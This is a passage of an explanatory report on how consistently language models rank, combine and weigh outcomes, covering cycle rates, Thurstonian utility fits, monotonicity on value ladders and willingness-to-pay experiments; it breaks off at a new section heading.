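# How coherently language models judge several consequences, and what this means for choosing among actions

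## What does it mean to judge consequences singly and in combination?

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text from a vast body of examples, and that its developers have then trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask these models what to do, and increasingly let them act by buying things, sending messages, and writing and running code. Most actions have several consequences, some good and some bad. A consequence, or outcome, here means a described state of affairs that an action brings about or may bring about. Researchers have begun to ask how models judge outcomes, and whether a model's judgements of many outcomes are consistent with one another. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have asked the same question about people since the early twentieth century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

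Suppose a town council can afford only one of two plans. Closing the main street to cars would make the air much cleaner, which the council values at +9, but reduce shopkeepers' trade, which it values at −5. Planting trees and putting out benches would bring two small benefits, valued at +3 and +2. If the council simply adds these values, the closure scores 4 and the trees and benches score 5, so the second plan ranks higher.

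Councillors who agree on every number can still disagree about what to do, because adding the numbers is only one way to choose between the plans. A councillor who looks only at the best thing each plan offers will vote for the closure. One who looks only at the worst thing will vote for the trees. Averaging gives the closure 2 and the trees 2.5, so it agrees with addition. But if the tree plan also includes a drinking fountain worth +0.5, its sum rises to 5.5 while its average falls to about 1.8, below the closure's 2.

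"Judging many consequences" can therefore mean at least four tasks: ranking many separate outcomes, tracking one outcome as it gets better or worse, valuing several outcomes that occur together, and weighing outcomes that may or may not occur. A model can do well at one task and badly at another.

### Ranking separate outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring clean air to busy shops. When researchers ask a language model to choose between two descriptions, they observe which one it picks. They disagree about whether anything like wanting underlies these choices, but the definitions below don't depend on the answer.

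In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had models choose between them two at a time. Ranking such a list in a single order requires preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If she instead prefers water to tea, her preferences form a cycle. When preferences over a finite list are complete and transitive, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water.

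Both conditions have critics. A person choosing among five objects who knows that she likes the first best has no need to rank the other four. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*; most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking transitivity. Some gaps may be hard to fill, such as whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza is worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A model that must answer "A" or "B" will choose one even when it has no ranking of the two, and its answer alone won't show that the ranking was missing.

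Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, the green ball in box 2 to the one in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 to the one in box 1. In each comparison, the other two colours tie. The buyer therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1, so no box is best.

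Even if a model ranks every outcome correctly, its ranking often doesn't settle which combination is better, because it gives the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are in value. In the council's case, the order is clean air, trees, benches, lost trade. If the value of clean air rises from 9 to 11, the order stays the same, but the closure's total rises to 6, which makes it the better plan.

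### One outcome, better or worse

The next task varies how good one outcome is. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) do this with value ladders. Each ladder has seven versions of an outcome, called rungs, which differ in a single property and run from worst to best. They compare every rung with the same rival outcomes and record the win rate, which is the share of repeated choices in which the model picks the rung over its rival.

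Monotonicity means that improving an option never makes a model less likely to pick it against the same rival. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 for seven successively better versions of an option satisfy this rule. If the fifth rate were 0.48, they would violate it, because the model would pick the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth. The rule applies only to properties where more is better. A third spoon of sugar may make tea worse, for example, and Ajayi and colleagues tried to exclude such cases.

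A clear enough reversal is also a preference cycle: the model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but prefers B to the improved A. A transitivity test on a list of unrelated outcomes can't detect this cycle, because the list doesn't contain the improved A. For this reason, Ajayi and colleagues think a fitted ranking proves less than it seems to. Following an argument from philosophy, they hold that it is easy to find utilities that fit a fixed set of stated preferences, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases.

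### Several outcomes at once

Additivity means that the value of several things together equals the sum of their separate values. If an apple is worth 5 to someone and a hat 7, the two together are worth 12. The council assumed additivity in its arithmetic without arguing for it.

Treating the value of a combination as the sum of the values of its parts is a special assumption. A left shoe alone is worth almost nothing, and so is a right shoe, but the pair is worth a good deal, and there is no contradiction in valuing them this way. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the examples of a knife and fork, and of a football team whose mediocre players work well together and beat a team of brilliant loners. G. E. Moore warned against the assumption in 1903, and Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, raises the same doubt about whether a life is exactly as good as the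 sum of its days. An outcome can even be good in one combination and bad in another. On a view inspired by Kant that Brown discusses, happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when she is vicious.

Adding the values of separate consequences can go wrong in two further ways. One, which Brown stresses, is double counting. If the council lists both "cleaner air" and "fewer asthma attacks", the value given to cleaner air may already include part of the value of fewer asthma attacks. The other problem is an arbitrary zero point. An outcome worth 6 beats a pair worth 3 and 2. Adding 2 to the value of every single outcome leaves their ranking and the distances between them unchanged, but the pair now wins by 9 to 8. Sums make sense only when zero has a definite meaning, such as "no better and no worse than nothing happening", and choices between two single outcomes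 don't by themselves fix such a point.

Single judgements can also be vague about what else is true. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat may mean that they would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. Someone who already has a cat may mean that they would rather have both animals than only the cat. The short descriptions that researchers show to models often don't specify this.

So valuing a bundle at more or less than the sum of its parts is not by itself a sign of incoherence in a model. It depends on whether the parts affect each other's value and whether the model departs from the sum in an orderly way. The closest real counterpart to the council's choice is an experiment in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models judged which of two people is morally better. In one pair, the summed ratings of the single acts favour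 one person, but all ten models rank the other higher. The models were judging character rather than an action's consequences, and people don't simply add when they judge character either. In earlier psychological studies that the paper reviews, the worst deed dominated people's judgements, and good deeds only partly made up for it.

### Outcomes that may not happen

The council also assumed that everything on the list would happen. If the cleaner air is only 50 per cent likely and the loss of trade is certain, the closure is worth half of 9, minus 5, which is −0.5. This is an expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case, a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10 per cent chance of $100. If each dollar adds one unit of utility, the gamble is worth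 10 and the guaranteed $5 is worth 5.

Someone who takes the $5 can still be following the same rule, if $100 is worth less than ten times as much to her as $5. The rule also faces deeper objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists risk aversion, imprecise probabilities, goods that can't be measured on a common scale, and infinite values as challenges to it.

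Adding up the possible results of a gamble is in one respect safer than adding up a bundle, because the results exclude one another and so can't work together as two shoes do. A coin toss for either the left shoe or the right one never produces a pair. But the task also requires a belief, meaning here the probability that the model states for an uncertain event. A model may have steady utilities and erratic beliefs, or sound beliefs that it ignores when it chooses. It may also handle dollar gambles perfectly, where the question supplies every number, yet have no stable value for clean air.

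### Coherent, correct, repeatable

A model's judgements are coherent if they agree with one another under a stated rule, such as transitivity. Coherent judgements can still be wrong. For example, a safety inspector who ranks dangers by how loud they are might put a fire alarm first, a dropped pan second and a gas leak last. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and it would be the same a week later, but it wrongly treats a dropped pan as more dangerous than a gas leak.

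The psychologist Kenneth Hammond treated coherence and correspondence as separate standards for human judgement. As Dunwoody (2009) summarises in *Introduction to the special issue*, coherence criteria come from logic or another formal model, while correspondence criteria measure accuracy about events in the world. Moral judgements can't be checked against an agreed fact like the gas leak, so researchers usually compare them with what people think. Ajayi and colleagues therefore distinguish coherent values from reasonable ones, which fall within the range that a pluralistic society can accept.

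Repeatability is a separate property. A single judgement is reliable in this sense if the model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. A language model can do this without understanding anything. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) describes a small model, meant to tell whether two sentences had the same meaning, that was 100 per cent consistent because it answered "equivalent" every time.

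*DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when AI agents should ask before acting, provides a subtler example. Models were just as consistent on cases that divided the human annotators as on cases where the annotators agreed. The share of cases in which a model made the same decision on all five trials was 0.807 where annotators had split two to one and 0.782 where they were unanimous. More consistent models did tend to agree more with the human majority (a correlation of 0.588), so consistency and agreement with people are related, but measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

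Asking a model the same question many times doesn't make its judgments coherent either. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models in two ways what a person would pay. Suppose a model says that the person would pay at most $1,500 for one flat and $1,800 for another. If both have the same listed price, it should also say that the second could cost $300 more before she had no preference between them. If its answer instead averages $200 over hundreds of repeats, averaging has removed the noise, but the model's judgments still disagree. Ford and colleagues found large, lasting disagreements of this kind. They also point out that a model could pass their test and still be wrong about the person's tastes.

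### How researchers ask, and why the answers move

The most common method is the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues show the model two descriptions, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. Other researchers ask for a rating, a price, a stated probability, or an open answer that a person or a second model then has to classify. *UtilityBench* (2026) asks judge models to look at several questions at once and pick those where a wrong answer would have the greatest and the least consequences. A statistical model then turns many such picks into one scale. Each format has limitations. A single forced choice doesn't show how much more the model prefers the chosen option, while a rating does only if a 7 means the same from one question to the next.

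The answers change because the model's input is the whole prompt, including the order of the options and the letters in front of them. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so researchers usually ask in both orders. If the model answers "A" both times, it has picked each outcome once, and the win rate is 0.5. Pooling the two orders keeps this position bias from being mistaken for a preference between the outcomes, but it also makes the bias look like indifference. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports the order effect as a separate score, from 0 for a model whose choice always changes with the order to 1 for a model whose choice never does.

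Wording also affects how ready a model is to act. *DelegationBench* includes six small sets of scenarios that separately vary whether a risky-sounding word appears and whether the context makes the action consequential. The word alone made some models more ready to act and others less.

Tak and colleagues count a preference as coherent only if the ordering stays the same when the framing or the way of asking changes, so any shift is a failure by their standard. But some psychologists think that people construct an overall preference when they are asked for it, rather than recalling one they already hold. If models do the same, they have no settled value before the question, so a shift with the wording is not an error in measuring one.

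### The hypothesis

One hypothesis is that language models judge single outcomes reliably but become inconsistent when they have to compare outcomes across cases, combine them or weight them by probability. A second is that a model must combine outcomes coherently to choose reliably, meaning to regularly pick an action that serves the stated aim. If the second is true, the inconsistency described in the first matters for choosing actions. Both are open. The first is wrong if the single judgements are already unreliable, or if the combined ones turn out to be consistent. The second is wrong if a model can regularly pick good actions even though its judgements of their consequences are inconsistent with each other.

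## How is coherence measured?

Researchers measure coherence in two main ways. One is to collect a model's choices over a fixed list of outcomes and check whether a single ranking could explain them. The other is to improve one outcome step by step and check whether the model picks it more often. A model can pass one check and fail the other even when both are done correctly, so a claim that a model is coherent means little unless we know which check was used.

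### Counting cycles

The cycle rate is the share of triples of outcomes for which the preferences form a cycle. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. A cycle needs at least three outcomes. Three drinks make three pairs, so someone who has to pick one drink from each pair can answer in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Six of these patterns fit a ranking, one for each possible order of the drinks, and the other two are the cycle above and its reverse. Someone who tossed a fair coin for each pair would produce all eight patterns equally often, so 25 per cent would be cycles. This is the natural baseline for a measured cycle rate.

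There is no need to count longer cycles separately, because each contains a cycle of three if the chooser has compared every pair, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes. For example, if she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, she has also chosen between A and C. If she chose A, then A, C and D form a cycle. If she chose C, then A, B and C form one.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses a shortcut for counting cycles that works when every pair of outcomes has an answer. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one outcome beats the other two, and an outcome that beats s others is the winner in s(s − 1)/2 such triples. The number of cycles is therefore the total number of triples minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all outcomes. For example, if four outcomes beat 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, the sum is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. Four outcomes form four triples, so there are no cycles.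 If they beat 2, 2, 1 and 1 others, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the other two triples are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form more than 20 million triples, so they sampled triples at random. They found a cycle rate below 1 per cent for their largest models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates between 4.7 and 15.3 per cent for three models that judged which of two long answers to a question was better. With 500 outcomes and strict choices, at most about 25.2 per cent of triples can be cyclic, and choosing by coin toss comes close to that maximum.

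A model can have a low rate of cycles without having a useful ranking. For example, a model that always answers "A" has a pooled win rate of 0.5 for every pair, so it has no cycles of strict preferences. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that counting ties as a third kind of answer raises the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four outcomes from two to four, so the 25 per cent baseline holds only for strict preferences.

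An isolated blunder also barely changes the rate. Suppose a model's choices follow a single ranking of 500 outcomes, except that it picks the worst over the best. This choice creates 498 cycles, one for each outcome in between, or about 0.002 per cent of all triples. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that the classical test based on counting cyclic triples has limited power to detect choices that no single scale fits, because it uses only triples and doesn't combine information across all the comparisons.

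### When the same question gets different answers

Models don't always repeat their choices, so researchers have to decide what counts as a preference. Suppose a model follows the order tea, coffee, water in 90 per cent of its choices for each pair. If a researcher takes the majority answer for each pair, there is no cycle. If she draws one answer at random for each pair, the chance of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent. A cycle rate of 9 per cent can therefore come from random variation in the answers of a model with a consistent ranking.

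A model can also give an internally consistent ranking in every run, but a different one each time. *Can LLMs Rank?* therefore measures consistency within a run separately from variation between runs. It measures the variation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, set three standards for coherence when a model's choices vary. The weakest requires the model to follow a single ranking at least half the time for every pair, and a stricter version requires at least nine tenths. The third allows the model to switch between several rankings, as long as every choice follows one of them.

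A model that switches between rankings can produce a cycle in its majority answers even though each ranking is sensible. Suppose a model uses the orders tea–coffee–water, coffee–water–tea and water–tea–coffee a third of the time each. It then picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, each two thirds of the time. A researcher who looked only at the majorities might conclude that the model had no ranking, when it had three. Researchers disagree about whether one ranking or several describe language models better, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several.

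Averaging can also make choices look more orderly than they are. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of moral violations at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model. Only 13 of the 60 sets met the standard that allows switching. When they averaged each model's 12 sets into one, four of the five models met it, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed on all 12 of its separate sets. Almost everyone pools the two presentation orders to remove position bias, which is the same kind of averaging on a smaller scale.

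### One utility for every outcome

A bare ranking leaves out how firm each preference is. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one comparison to the next. Each time, the chooser's utility for x is a random draw from a bell curve, her utility for y is a draw from another, and she picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that she picks x is

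P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here μ(x) is the average utility of x, and σ(x) is its spread, or how much the utility varies around that average. Φ turns the number in the brackets into a probability, the share of a standard bell curve below that number, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The chooser picks x whenever the utility drawn for x minus the utility drawn for y is above zero. Because the draws are independent and each follows a bell curve, their difference also follows a bell curve. Its centre is μ(x) − μ(y), and its squared spread is the sum of the two squared spreads. The formula gives the probability that this difference is above zero.

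Fitting the model means finding the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of them. They begin with random pairs, fit the model, and then ask further questions about pairs whose average utilities look close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.

The formula uses the averages only through their differences, so adding 10 to every μ doesn't change any prediction. Doubling every μ and every σ doesn't either. The fitted utilities therefore have no natural zero, which matters when adding them up.

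The usual evidence for a single ranking is accuracy on held-out choices. Researchers fit utilities to some of a language model's choices between pairs of outcomes, then count how often those utilities correctly predict the rest. If the choices were unrelated, accuracy would be about 50 per cent. If one ranking lies behind them, picks of A over B and B over C predict a pick of A over C, even though the fit never used that pair. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied this test to seven models in four subject areas, with a pass mark of 85 per cent. All 28 fits passed, averaging 94.4 per cent, and the paper concludes that a single ranking describes each model's choices well.

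Accuracy can be high even when many of the model's choices are inconsistent. Suppose that 80 per cent of the held-out pairs are lopsided, such as $500,000 against $10, and the fit predicts them all correctly, but the model chooses at random on the rest. Accuracy is then 90 per cent, even though the model has no consistent preference between outcomes of similar value. Accuracy also ignores how firm the preferences are. If the fit gives an outcome a 51 per cent chance of being chosen, the prediction counts as correct whether the model picked that outcome 51 times in a hundred or every time.

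Pooling answers from the two presentation orders improves the fit. Mazeika and colleagues take this as strong evidence that a model which always answers "A" to a question, whichever option comes first, is expressing indifference between the options. But pooling would also improve the fit if the model had a bias towards "A" that showed only when two outcomes were nearly equal, so the better fit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

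### Is a fitted utility cheap?

Ajayi and colleagues object that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. This is true when the comparisons barely overlap. If a researcher splits 500 outcomes into 250 separate pairs, no outcome appears twice, so some ranking will fit whatever the model answers. A Thurstonian fit also always produces best-fitting values for μ and σ, even when the choices are full of cycles, which it treats as noise.

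When the comparisons overlap, random choices are unlikely to fit a ranking exactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of choices, but only about 3.6 million of those patterns match a ranking. Coin tosses would therefore match a ranking about once in ten million attempts. Random answers also wouldn't allow accurate prediction of held-out choices.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses representation theorems to show how much passing a test of this kind establishes. These theorems prove that choices obey certain rules if and only if some utility function (or set of probabilities, or both) accounts for them. A model that passes such a test can't fail another test of the same standard on the same data. But many different utility functions can account for a finite set of choices, and they may imply different choices in untested cases.

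The objection therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. Held-out pairs come from the same list as the pairs used for fitting, so success on them doesn't show how the model would judge a slightly better or worse version of one of the outcomes.

### Following an outcome up a ladder

Value ladders supply such versions. Ajayi and colleagues repeat each comparison between a rung and a rival 20 times, 10 in each order, and the seven win rates against one rival form a curve. The curve is strictly monotone if it never falls:

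p1 ≤ p2 ≤ p3 ≤ p4 ≤ p5 ≤ p6 ≤ p7

With 100 ladders and 30 rivals, each model has 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that pass. One answer out of 20 moves a win rate by 0.05, which can be enough to make a curve fail. Level stretches don't make a curve fail. The model that always answers "A" has a win rate of 0.5 on every rung, so all its curves pass, even though its answers don't depend on the improvements. A high score therefore shows that the win rates rarely fell, but not that they rose.

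A single small dip makes a curve fail strict monotonicity, so Ajayi and colleagues also report isotonic R², which measures how close a curve comes to one that never falls. They find the nearest such curve and calculate the share of the variation in win rates that it accounts for. The earlier example of a curve with one dip had win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. The nearest curve that never falls replaces 0.50 and 0.48 with their average, 0.49, and leaves the rest unchanged. The squared errors add up to 0.0002, against a total squared variation of about 0.49, so R² is about 0.9996 even though the curve fails strict monotonicity.

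The version they use is bidirectional, meaning it also fits the nearest curve that never rises and keeps the better of the two results. A model that rated an outcome lower with every improvement would therefore also score 1.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks for an upward trend, using the individual answers rather than the seven win rates. For every pair of rungs, it compares each answer on the lower rung with each answer on the higher one and counts how often the model rejected the lower rung but picked the higher. The trend is significant if a count this high would occur less than 5 per cent of the time with no trend. A curve can easily pass despite local dips, but a flat curve fails even though it is monotone.

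In this experiment, the test also probably makes trends look more certain than they are. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer each time. The answers to ten repeats of the same prompt are therefore nearly identical, but the test treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Their last check is whether a rung's position helps predict the language model's choices. For each ladder they have 210 combinations of rung and rival. They fit a statistical model to 80 per cent of these, using the rung's position and a separate number for how hard each rival is to beat, and then predict the choices in the other 20 per cent. They score the predictions by AUC, the chance that a trial in which the language model picked the rung gets a higher predicted probability of picking the rung than a trial in which it picked the rival. Knowing which rivals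 are strong already helps prediction, so 50 per cent is too low a baseline. They therefore shuffle the rung labels 200 times, refit each time, and see how often the shuffled labels predict as well as the true ones. If they rarely do, the rung's position helps predict the choices. This would also be true if the language model picked rungs steadily less often going up the ladder, because the check measures accuracy and not the direction of the trend.

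These measures can give very different results for the same model. For the base version of GLM-4.5, which its developer had not yet trained to answer questions, only 10.1 per cent of curves were strictly monotone, but isotonic R² averaged 0.964 and 87.4 per cent of curves had a significant trend. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this model's curves run strongly in the wrong direction, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of the Jonckheere–Terpstra test as detecting only upward trends. More likely, the discrepancy arose because they scored this model using the probabilities it assigned to its answers. These are almost never exactly equal, so even a tiny dip could stop a curve from counting as strictly monotone.

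### A coherent chooser who fails monotonicity

The measures can disagree even when there is no noise in the data and the Thurstonian model is exactly right. Suppose a chooser's utility for y has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and her utility for x has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5. An improved x has an average of 1.2 but a spread of 1.5. It might be a bicycle with a motor added, which she likes slightly better on the whole but values very differently from day to day. The formula gives these win rates:

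| Comparison | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | Φ(1 / √0.5) = Φ(1.41) | 92% |
| Improved x against x | Φ(0.2 / √2.5) = Φ(0.13) | 55% |
| Improved x against y | Φ(1.2 / √2.5) = Φ(0.76) | 78% |

Her majority choices rank improved x above x and x above y, so there is no cycle. The Thurstonian model fits exactly because the numbers come from it. But improving x lowers its win rate against y from 92 to 78 per cent, so she fails strict monotonicity. The win rate falls because the spread grows proportionally more than the gap between the averages, so y wins more often by chance.

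She satisfies what economists call weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) identifies this with ordinary transitivity of the preference relation. She violates strong stochastic transitivity, which also requires a to beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. The improved x would have to beat y at least 92 per cent of the time, but it does so only 78 per cent of the time. If every rung beats the one below it at least half the time, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees a monotone curve, but weak stochastic transitivity doesn't. A model can therefore have almost no cycles and many falling curves without contradiction.

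Unequal spreads make this possible. If every outcome has the same spread, a larger gap in average utility always means a higher win rate, and strong stochastic transitivity holds. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) defines the Thurstone model with equal spreads and lists it among the models that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The version that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own spread, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

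A result in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) implies that a Thurstonian chooser with unequal spreads must still satisfy an intermediate rule, moderate stochastic transitivity. The improved x must beat y at least as often as x beats y or as the improved x beats x, whichever is lower, which here means at least 55 per cent of the time. This limits how many of the falls on real ladders can be explained by unequal spreads. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose directly between rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the better rung 97.3 per cent of the time on average. For two rungs with that direct win rate, a Thurstonian chooser who usually picks the lower rung over a rival must pick the higher rung over that rival at least as often, or at least 97.3 per cent of the time, whichever is lower. Some neighbouring rungs are surely closer than the average pair. But where a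 language model clearly prefers the better rung and that rung's win rate against the rival still drops sharply, the Thurstonian model doesn't fit those choices.

The imaginary chooser may also not be behaving well. The formula draws her utilities for x and the improved x independently, so she often values the improved version less. If she could see every time that it was better, its utility would never be below that of x, and its win rate against y couldn't fall. The rungs on a ladder are supposed to be obviously better or worse than one another, which is the best reason to ask for monotonicity there. When the value of an improvement is uncertain, a less confident choice may be sensible.

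### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | Triples of outcomes that no ranking fits | Ties, rare but serious blunders, and changes in win rate that don't reverse a preference |
| Thurstonian fit, scored on held-out choices | Whether one set of utilities predicts other choices from the same list | Disorder among close outcomes, and behaviour on new versions of an outcome |
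| Strict monotonicity | Any fall in win rate as an outcome improves | The size of the fall, and whether the model responds to the improvement at all |
| Isotonic R² | How closely a curve follows a steady rise or a steady decline | Small reversals and, in the bidirectional version, the direction |
| Jonckheere–Terpstra test | An upward trend across the single answers | Local dips, and the difference between a level curve and a disordered one |
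| Held-out test with shuffled labels | Whether a rung's position helps to predict choices | Whether the rungs are in the right order step by step |

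## Are judgements of single outcomes reliable, and do they fit one ranking?

The hypothesis that models fail at combining consequences rests on the assumption that they judge each consequence well on its own. Few experiments test this directly. Researchers usually pool many answers and compare the result with people's answers or with a single ranking, which is a sensible way to find out which outcomes a model tends to favour. But an agent deciding whether to delete a file usually acts on a single answer, and single answers can vary far more than pooled ones.

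### How much harm would a wrong answer do?

*UtilityBench* estimates how much harm a wrong answer to each of its 15,000 questions would do, in order to test whether language models hold back when a mistake would be more harmful. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose can cause an overdose, while an error in a practice algebra problem is easy to correct. Other language models served as judges. Each judge saw four questions at a time and assumed that an ordinary adult relied on a definite but wrong answer. It then picked the question where this would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least.

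The developers made 18,750 of these groups of four. Two models drawn at random from a pool of three judged each group. If they disagreed, the third model judged it too, and if there was still no majority, so did two models from a second pool. The developers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Thurstonian model, which gives each question a score so that the odds of picking one question over another equal the ratio of their scores. On the final scale, a correct answer is worth 1 and the median penalty for an error is 2. The penalties range from 0.07 to about 105.

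Twenty-five master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choice as the models for 1,500 of the questions, with three students judging each group of four. The Spearman correlation between the students' ranking and the models' ranking was 0.71. Like Kendall's τ, this measure is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.71 means that the students and the models put about three in four pairs of questions in the same order, compared with one in two by chance.

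Some of this agreement could come from the type of question, since almost anyone would rank medical questions above trivia. To test this, the developers sorted the questions into 38 groups, by source and by whether they had an answer, and shuffled the models' scores within each group. None of 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high as the observed 0.71, so the students and the models also tended to agree about questions of the same type. The test doesn't show how much of the 0.71 comes from this agreement within types.

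The correlation describes pooled judgements, and pooling can produce strong agreement even when individual judgements agree only weakly. If the scores of any two judges correlated at only 0.3, the average scores of two groups of ten such judges would correlate at 0.81. The results in *UtilityBench* fit this pattern, because agreement rose as the developers pooled more judgements from either models or people. The correlation is also little evidence of reliability in the sense used here, because it compares models with people rather than a model's first answer with its second.

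Another experiment with the same questions gives some reason to doubt models' judgements of how serious a single error would be. Half the questions have no proper answer, so a model should decline them. The developers told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering, and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises the most serious errors most heavily. The instruction raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 0.14 and that of MiMo V2.5 by 0.10, but GPT-5.6 Luna's by only 0.01 and Qwen3.7 Plus's by even less. The developers suggest that models still have difficulty estimating how serious an error would be from one question in isolation. They may be right, but a model could also estimate this well and answer anyway.

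### One value, two ways of asking

Ford and colleagues tested individual valuations more strictly by asking for the same value in two ways. They used flights that differed in travel time and airline; apartments that differed in size, commute, number of bedrooms and building type; and hotel rooms that differed in star rating. Each prompt also described what a person wanted, such as a low fare, with some willingness to pay more for a much shorter trip.

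One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to have no preference. A positive answer means the person prefers the second offer, because its price would have to rise to make the two offers equally attractive.

Suppose a model, asked about two flights separately, estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for a flight that costs $220, and at most $420 for a faster flight that costs $360. The slower flight would leave her $80 better off and the faster one $60, so the slower flight is the better offer by $20. But when a single question names both flights, with the same traveller and prices, the model estimates that the faster flight would have to cost $30 more before she had no preference. That makes the faster flight the better offer by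 $30.

The comparison relies on one assumption from economics, that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. It assumes nothing about how the value of a flight depends on its length or airline. Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to each of six models, 15 times each, and averaged the answers. They had 48 pairs of offers for which they could compare the two methods:

| Model | Pairs where the amounts disagree (of 48) | Pairs where the preferred offer reverses (of 48) |
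|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 |

They counted a disagreement only when random variation between repeats was unlikely to explain it. A model with fully consistent values would still fail on two or three of the 48 pairs by chance. They counted a reversal only when each method clearly favoured a different offer.

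Disagreements about amounts are therefore common, but reversals are rare, with 19 in 288 comparisons (about 7 per cent). This supports a modest claim that models judge single outcomes reliably, in that they usually don't contradict themselves about which offer is better, even when they do about how much better it is. But the absence of a reversal doesn't always mean that the methods agreed, because one of them may have shown no clear preference.

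The number of disagreements is also a poor guide to their size. Ford and colleagues looked for the item values that best fit all of a model's answers, and measured the typical remaining error. For flights and apartments, this error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the average price, which many buyers would ignore. For hotels, it was between 19 and 45 per cent. Qwen 3.6 had the fewest disagreements in the table but the largest error for hotels. Its answers may have varied more between repeats, which would make a disagreement harder to establish.

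Models were also inconsistent when a difference of a single kind was split into small steps. If a person would pay $80 to shorten a flight by four hours, the amounts they would pay for sixteen steps of 15 minutes each should add up to $80. Ford and colleagues tested this on two paths of flight times and two of apartment sizes. With two steps, GPT-OSS 120B's total differed from its direct answer by 8 per cent of the price on average. With sixteen steps, the difference was 36 per cent. All six models did worse with sixteen steps than with two. Rounding could produce this pattern, since a model that gives at least $10 for even the smallest improvement will reach at least $160 after sixteen steps.

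The experiment by Ford and colleagues shows that a developer who builds a shopping agent can change some of its purchases by asking for prices one item at a time. It doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, who also give different prices when the question changes, because Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions. It also doesn't show which of the two methods comes closer to what the person wants, and it used only one wording for each kind of question.

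### Five hundred outcomes in one order

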